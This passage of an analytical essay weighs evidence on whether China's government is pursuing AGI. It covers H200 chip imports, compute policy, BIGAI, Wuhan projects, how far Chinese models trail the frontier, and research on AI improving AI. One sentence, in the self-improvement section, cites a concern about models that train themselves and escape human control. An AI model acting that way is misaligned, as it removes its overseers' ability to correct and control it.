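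Far more H200s remained outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting to enter, according to Reuters's sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In principle they could do 60 times as much work as one company's 10,000. Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

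The figure of 600,000 is uncertain, because it comes from two anonymous people and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of these sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip, but a year earlier an H200 server cost about 250,000 yuan ($35,000) per chip on China's unofficial market. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in an earlier quarter, or it may not yet have been paid for much of the stock. The unofficial price tripled within a year, so whatever the true number, Beijing clearly admitted far fewer chips than companies wanted.

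### Why Beijing held back

Officials reportedly feared that a flood of American chips would take customers from Chinese chip makers, that the chips might create cybersecurity risks, and that China would become dependent on a supplier that Washington controls. They relented in July because demand for compute was so high.

Officials also seem to have treated training differently from inference, the everyday use of trained models. The Information reported that companies could buy H200s for training, but that officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called the change a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and give Chinese chip makers time to catch up. A government with no interest in frontier models would have had little reason to make an exception for training.

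The constraint reading predicted that Beijing would seek every chip it could get, but Beijing did not. The expectation reading correctly predicted that Beijing would give up speed for other goals, but it also predicted that new chips would go mainly to serving users. The coexistence reading predicted that frontier labs would get a protected share of the chips, which is roughly what the July policy gave them, although the share was small.

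### What the refusal says about AGI timing

The refusal is better evidence about when leaders expect AGI than about whether they want it. Suppose someone initially thinks three views are equally likely to prevail in Beijing. The probabilities of refusal are invented.

| View in Beijing | Chance of keeping out most H200s | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is likely by 2030, and the first country to build it wins | 10% | 8% |
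| AGI matters, but is more than ten years away | 50% | 42% |
| AGI should not affect policy | 60% | 50% |

The first view falls from 33% to 8%, while the ratio between the other two barely changes. A leader who wants AGI in the late 2030s can accept losing a year of training now.

This calculation may exaggerate how much refusing foreign chips would hurt China. Chinese companies were already training on Blackwell-class chips abroad, and could apparently use many of their licensed H200s there too. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing could therefore keep foreign chips out of its own data centres without stopping frontier research. If that raises the chance of refusal under the first view from 10% to 25%, the first view's final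 probability is 19%, still well below where it started.

The new American rule should make Beijing's next decision on chip imports more informative. If Chinese companies lose their access abroad, the H200s in Hong Kong will be much more valuable to them. A government that expected AGI soon should then let in as many chips as it could. If Beijing still kept them out, the first view would be very hard to defend.

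### Self-reliance as a long-term AGI policy

People who think Beijing wants AGI can reply that rejecting Nvidia is part of the plan to get there. A country that depends on its rival for chips can lose its supply when it needs them most. Washington has changed its chip rules so often that no Chinese planner could count on Nvidia for ten years, and its November rule on remote access strengthened the case for doing without the company.

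The argument also rests on what chip makers need in order to improve: sales to pay for the next design, and programmers who use their software and report problems. Nvidia's advantage depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers already know. Huawei has an alternative called CANN, but companies have little reason to struggle with it while they can buy Nvidia's chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that guarantee a minimum of demand for Chinese chips. On this view, China gives up some progress now by keeping out H200s, in exchange for a secure supply of chips later.

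Whether the exchange makes sense depends on when AGI arrives. Graylin cites projections in the US Congress that in 2028 China will make a chip as good as the H200, which Nvidia sold in 2024. His Chinese contacts thought that domestic machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest circuits on a chip, were about five years away. Chips that caught up in the 2030s would be little help to a planner who expected AGI in 2029, but one who expected it in 2040 might consider the delay well worth accepting.

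The reply therefore counters the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but it does not support the claim that Beijing expects AGI soon. A government that never thought about AGI could have adopted the same policy, since it would still want a secure supply of chips.

### Clusters, networks and cloud computing

China's plans for computing infrastructure give another view of its priorities, because frontier training needs very large clusters and everyday use does not.

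| Measure | How it works | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Very large clusters | Thousands of AI chips work as one system | Training |
| National computing network | Sends jobs to data centres with spare capacity | Everyday use |
| East Data, West Computing | Builds data centres where land and power are cheap | Both |
| Public cloud | Lets companies and agencies rent shared machines | Everyday use |
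| State purchase and leasing of compute | Gives data centres a reliable customer | Mostly everyday use |
| Compute vouchers | Pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing power | Everyday use and small training jobs |

The clusters are the only measure that mainly serves frontier training, and the Five-Year Plan's wording on them is cautious. According to Triolo, the State Council wants officials to "explore" building ultra-large clusters, the same undemanding verb it uses for general-purpose AI. The State Council made firmer requests in the Opinions and at the June 2026 meeting, but it published no budget with either.

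The measures for everyday use are more concrete. The State Council supports government purchases and leasing of compute, and it wants to lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, 300 million yuan of vouchers for using models and 100 million yuan for training data. At 250,000 yuan per chip, servers included, the compute money would buy only 2,400 H200s. But discounts spread over hundreds of firms could still help many of them try AI.

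East Data, West Computing, which began in 2022, could help with both training AI models and running them. Its data centres are in places such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap. Distance from cities matters little for training, but it may noticeably delay answers to users. A remote site is useful for frontier training only if it has enough good chips of its own, because the connections between data centres are too slow for most large training runs.

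The network also had problems in mid-2025. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Sinolytics, attributes them to mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and inefficient institutions. Kendra Schaefer adds in DigiChina's forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often without checking whether anyone would use them. She thinks the Plan's instruction to coordinate construction is an attempt to regain control over where local governments build.

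Schaefer also cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, though this does not mean that 72% of China's chips are idle. Schaefer attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own machines instead of renting from a cloud provider. These organisations compete with the large cloud providers for scarce AI chips, and their small installations tend to use them less efficiently. A hospital that needs its chips only during the day cannot easily lend them to a factory at night, but a cloud company can serve both.

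Moving more work to the cloud would therefore give China more useful compute from the chips it already has. It might also help frontier training indirectly, since Alibaba and Huawei both run large clouds and develop models. But Schaefer expects better coordination to benefit China whatever happens with export controls. A policy with such obvious advantages would be likely under any of the three readings, so it is weak evidence for one over the others.

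### Whether China has a secret AGI project

The government might be promoting adoption in public while running a central AGI programme in secret, which would change this picture. Neither Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke nor ChinaTalk found signs of such a programme in 2025. Their findings are useful, but they are more than a year old and rely on published material and conversations with experts, which might not reveal a secret programme.

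The absence of signs is stronger evidence against such a project if the project would be hard to hide. The original Manhattan Project left traces even though most of the roughly 130,000 people it employed at its peak didn't know what they were building. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

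An AGI project would need fewer people and more electricity. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and H200 chips draw about the same power each. Satellite images could show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Foreign suppliers might notice the orders for chips and memory, and researchers would notice if well-known colleagues stopped publishing.

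It would be much harder to tell what such a cluster was for. China is building many large data centres, and one that trained a secret model would look much like one that served shopping apps. A small project would be easier still to hide, because a few hundred researchers with 10,000 chips could work inside a university, a military institute or a company without attracting much attention. The absence of signs is therefore good evidence against a programme far larger than commercial AI, but weak evidence against a modest one.

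Beijing's treatment of the H200 is also evidence against the existence of a very large project, because the project's managers would have wanted the chips and had the influence to get them. They might have insisted on Chinese hardware for fear of sabotage, but then they would have had to accept chips two generations behind.

The state could also pursue AGI through companies, without a secret site. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups. He also notes press reports from July 2026 that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Heads of Chinese labs told him they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. If several leading labs stopped publishing at once while the state increased its stakes in them and gave them most of the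 imported chips, that would be the clearest sign yet of a central project.

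## State-backed research on general-purpose AI and the frontier companies

The Chinese state openly funds some AGI research. One institute in Beijing has AGI as its only mission, and many university groups study problems that a human-like AI would have to solve. But the strongest Chinese models come from companies, and in December 2026 the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the American frontier. Neither the state funding nor the companies' progress shows by itself that Beijing has a plan to reach AGI.

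### Papers on brain-inspired AI from 2018 to 2022

In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas and three colleagues at CSET looked for evidence of AGI research in what Chinese scientists had published. Their study is now history, since nearly all the papers are older than ChatGPT. They built their collection in four steps:

1. They drew up a dozen topics that they thought relevant to human-like AI, including memory, reasoning, self-awareness and learning through a body.
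2. They searched Chinese and English journal databases for these topics.
3. They scored the results on an expert's opinion, the journal, the funder, citations and downloads, then looked for more work by the authors of the best papers.
4. They discarded pure neuroscience and most routine applications, and after further searches had 850 papers.

Chinese scientists were working on every topic on the list. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and 61 of the papers discussed AGI in general rather than a specific problem. Hannas and his colleagues concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

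They also attributed 70% of the papers to five institutions in Beijing, led by Peking University. That share is probably too high, because they added up the five institutions' separate totals, which counts joint papers more than once.

The study is good evidence that China had many scientists who could contribute to AGI, but poor evidence of how much AGI mattered to the state. The researchers selected papers for their relevance to AGI and excluded thousands on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and "safe cities". They say the collection does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, in which routine applications were far more common. They also made no comparison with other countries. Work relevant to AGI may also have been done for other reasons. For example, an engineer might study how machines learn through a body only to help a robot find its way around a warehouse.

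They also started from a doubtful reading of the 2017 national AI plan, which they describe as announcing China's intent to create AGI. The plan mentions general-purpose AI only once, in a list of research topics. They did not focus on large language models, which have since produced most of the progress at the frontier, though they did acknowledge that imitating human cognition might not be the quickest route to AGI.

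### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, is the clearest case of public funding for AGI. Its exhibitor entry for a robotics fair, *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a non-profit supported by the Beijing city government and the science ministry, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. The Jamestown Foundation also lists the education ministry as a backer. In October 2022, BIGAI became the host of China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

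CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* calls BIGAI unique among Chinese labs in embracing AGI as its sole mission, and reports that it has premises for 1,000 staff. CSET's full profile reports that by 2023 it had recruited about 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities.

The director, Zhu Songchun, spent half his life in the United States before returning to China in 2020, according to The Guardian's *'I have to do it'* (2025). He rejects the huge language models behind the success of OpenAI and Google. His motto is "small data, big task", meaning that an intelligent agent should learn a wide range of tasks from little data, as a child does.

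BIGAI's best-known creation is Tongtong, an agent in a simulated world. Zhu described its development in a March 2026 interview, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Tongtong began in one small room with toys on a table and learned to pick them up and stack them. The researchers then gave it a whole room to walk around in, a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, and a simulated family. Later they placed it in a kindergarten, and then in a town where it had to ask different people to find out who was responsible for a stray cat.

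In the same interview, Zhu complained that the media portray the United States as reaching for the stars with AGI while China does "AI plus". He thinks most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. In BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, an article his institutes sponsored, he welcomes DeepSeek's success with so little computing power.

Translating 通用人工智能 is less of a problem here than it is with the national plans. CSET's translation of a speech by Zhu, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, uses "general purpose AI" rather than "AGI", while Hannas and his colleagues at CSET call Zhu's work AGI. "AGI" fits Zhu's work well because BIGAI's task is to build agents with the core human cognitive abilities.

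BIGAI therefore disproves the claim that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing expects AGI soon. A government trying to build AGI quickly would want most of its research money spent on the methods that have produced the strongest models, and BIGAI deliberately avoids them. Its approach looks more like long-term science, and success in a simulated town is still far from the ability to do most human intellectual work.

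### Wuhan as a test site

Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute in the inland city of Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as the test bed for a Chinese route to AGI and covers two projects in the same high-tech zone.

The first began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's administrators announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into the city's factories, businesses and laboratories. By September 2024, the computing centre behind it was reportedly serving 300 companies and had helped them develop more than 200 uses of AI.

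The second is a "large-scale social simulator". Zhu's institute, which Peking University leads, is building a virtual society of millions of people from data on individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies before adopting them, or to get early warning of trouble. The developers also hope that AI will become more general by interacting with this human activity, which is an ambitious version of the idea that deployment improves models.

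Hannas and his colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to the rest of the country if it shows promise. Their evidence for a national plan is thin. It consists mainly of a slogan on one institute's website, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", and China's habit of starting with local trials.

Their evidence of national funding is mixed. They say the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, confirmed its support for the simulator in its 2025 guide to AGI projects. But in the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents and doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulator. In another passage, it asks for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" for robots and other embodied agents, which is better evidence that it funds research on human-like AI.

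They report no test in which a model became more general through its work in Wuhan. A city government could also want the simulator for planning and crowd control, whether or not it leads to AGI. Zhu named monitoring population flows as one use.

### Many funded routes, on a modest scale

China's state funders support several routes to general AI, including brain science, embodied agents and large models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents this variety as a strength. It might well be one, but it makes the funding harder to interpret, because a funder may back many routes without having much confidence in any of them.

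Research costs little compared with what AGI would be worth, so even a sceptic has reason to fund some. To take invented numbers, suppose an official thinks a programme has a 1% chance of producing a technology worth 1 trillion yuan to China. The programme is then worth up to 10 billion yuan, even though the official is 99% sure it will fail. The existence of an AGI institute therefore reveals little about a government's expectations, and the amount of funding reveals more.

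The published figures do not allow an exact comparison with deployment, but they give a sense of scale.

| Programme | Main purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| BIGAI | AGI research | Premises for 1,000 staff |
| Wuhan AI Research | Large models that combine several kinds of data | 200 researchers planned |
| Wuhan AI Computing Center | Companies and research, including the city's AGI platform | 400 petaflops in 2024 |
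| Shanghai's AI vouchers | Adoption | 1 billion yuan |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Early-stage AI companies | 60 billion yuan |

BIGAI would spend 1 billion yuan a year, equal to the value of Shanghai's vouchers, if it filled its premises and each employee cost 1 million yuan a year, including equipment. The cost per employee is a guess. The Wuhan centre, which hundreds of companies share, has roughly the computing power of 400 Nvidia H200 chips, if both figures refer to 16-bit calculations. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026.

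The investment fund is not purely a deployment programme. It buys shares in young AI companies (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*), and some of them may be working towards AGI. Even so, state research explicitly about AGI appears to be small compared with the state's other spending on AI.

Local programmes are weaker evidence of research on general-purpose AI than their titles suggest. The Jamestown Foundation points to "general artificial intelligence" competitions in Inner Mongolia, with more than 120 companies, and Anhui, with more than 300 teams. Both were officially contests in innovation and application, and Anhui offered some winners subsidies if they set up their projects in the province. A Shanghai notice of April 2025 is closer to research, since it divides general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

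### How far Chinese models trail the frontier

Companies have come much closer to the frontier than the state institutes have. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it "a true frontier model" from a company with far fewer resources than its American rivals, and reported that it ranked second on one independent index and third on another.

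Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, explains that Moonshot made it by training K3 further. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before.

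*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the time gap. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
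| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, which is the source of the "three months" estimate. The gap grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. It also depends on the starting point. On 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro, the gap was only 52 days. Moonshot released the weights 12 days later.

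Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's average of about four months, and calculates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. These figures cover open-weight models from every country, but the leading ones are mostly Chinese.

The gap is larger in cyberattack skills. The British and American government institutes that test AI placed K3 below the leading American models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). But the British institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025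 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). American models had made exceptionally large jumps that spring, so K3 scored much lower despite being only a few months behind.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than three months.

Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier even though the government concentrated on deployment, so the prediction that they would be far behind has clearly failed. K3 and GLM 5.2 shocked the people who had expected this, as the essay in The Wire China noted. Companies had set their own research goals and found ways around the shortage of chips, partly by training abroad. This does not refute the expectation reading, which is about what leaders expect from AI, not how good Chinese engineers are.

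### Research on AI that improves AI

Chinese labs have also begun to use AI to build better AI, the route to AGI that many American labs favour. The most explicit example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which trains its models on records of its agents' work and calls this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环), according to Qian.

Neither the institute nor MiniMax used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement to describe its work, so a search of Chinese policy papers and speeches for American terms would miss much of this research. Qian does not think the institute or MiniMax was hiding anything. Automated coding saves money whatever a company believes about AGI, and Z.ai and Moonshot are also investing heavily in coding agents.

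MiniMax's report that AI writes 80% of its new code does not show how much faster its research has become. If coding took 30% of a project's time and AI did 80% of the coding instantly, the project would take 76% as long as before, so researchers would work about 1.3 times as fast. They would still spend the rest of their time choosing ideas and waiting for experiments, which need scarce chips. Likewise, the Shanghai institute's count of more than 100 new designs does not show whether any of them would improve a frontier model.

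The idea of self-improvement has also reached people close to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told a conference that July that an AI system should break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to refine its own behaviour. Because he made the remark after the lecture, it is only weak evidence of what the Politburo heard.

Official policy might eventually restrict such work. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing's insistence on human control as resistance to a form of AGI in which models train themselves and escape control. But the article cites no rule against research on self-improvement, and the Shanghai institute has state backing, so officials seem to accept such research for now, at least in its early forms.

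### What the state gives the companies, permits and restrains

Several Chinese companies say their goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive says the ultimate goal is superintelligence. Labs usually use "AGI" in a practical sense, to mean AI "smart enough to do human work", according to Graylin's report for Asia Society from the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. These aims would indicate a state strategy only if officials shared them, and how officials treat the companies is better evidence of that than what founders say.

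| The state supplies | The state permits | The state restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Office space, some compute and faster logistics | Public AGI goals | Most imports of advanced chips |
| Access to city and provincial leaders | Free release of model weights | Politically sensitive output |
| Capital, in return for shares | Sales to foreign customers | Stock market listings abroad |

Most of the state's support is ordinary industrial policy. A city would offer a battery maker offices and introductions too. Graylin reports that superiors assess local leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. An AGI lab could help with innovation, but a robot factory would also help with jobs and tax revenue, and would do so sooner.

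DeepSeek is a harder case because the state partly owns it. It has no conventional business model, and its valuation rests partly on the expectation of long-term state support. Such support would come closer to sharing the company's goal of AGI than merely leaving it alone would. But officials might also support DeepSeek because it is a famous national champion whose cheap models help others adopt AI. Other start-ups with plans abroad often resist giving the state a stake, since foreign customers may distrust a partly state-owned Chinese firm.

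Chinese authorities can stop a company that pursues a goal they dislike, so they evidently do not object to work on AGI. This is only limited evidence of the state's own goals, though, because permitting the work requires little of the authorities, and they permit many business plans that are not national goals.

The restraints suggest that Beijing has not adopted the companies' aims as its own. Officials who wanted these labs to reach AGI as soon as possible would have given them more of the available chips. Graylin's contacts said that regulators understand AI safety mainly as control of information, and developers already find the rules burdensome.

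The state may soon restrain the companies further by limiting foreign access to Chinese models. Chatham House cites reports that officials have discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). Graylin offers three possible reasons lab leaders had felt no pressure to stop publishing: the labs had not yet heard of the plan, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than it sounded.

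Such limits would show that Beijing considers the models valuable, but a government could want to protect them for commercial or military reasons without expecting AGI. The limits would also be expensive for the labs, because a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. If Beijing cut off much of that foreign revenue and still wanted the labs to pursue AGI at full speed, it would have to find them other funding.
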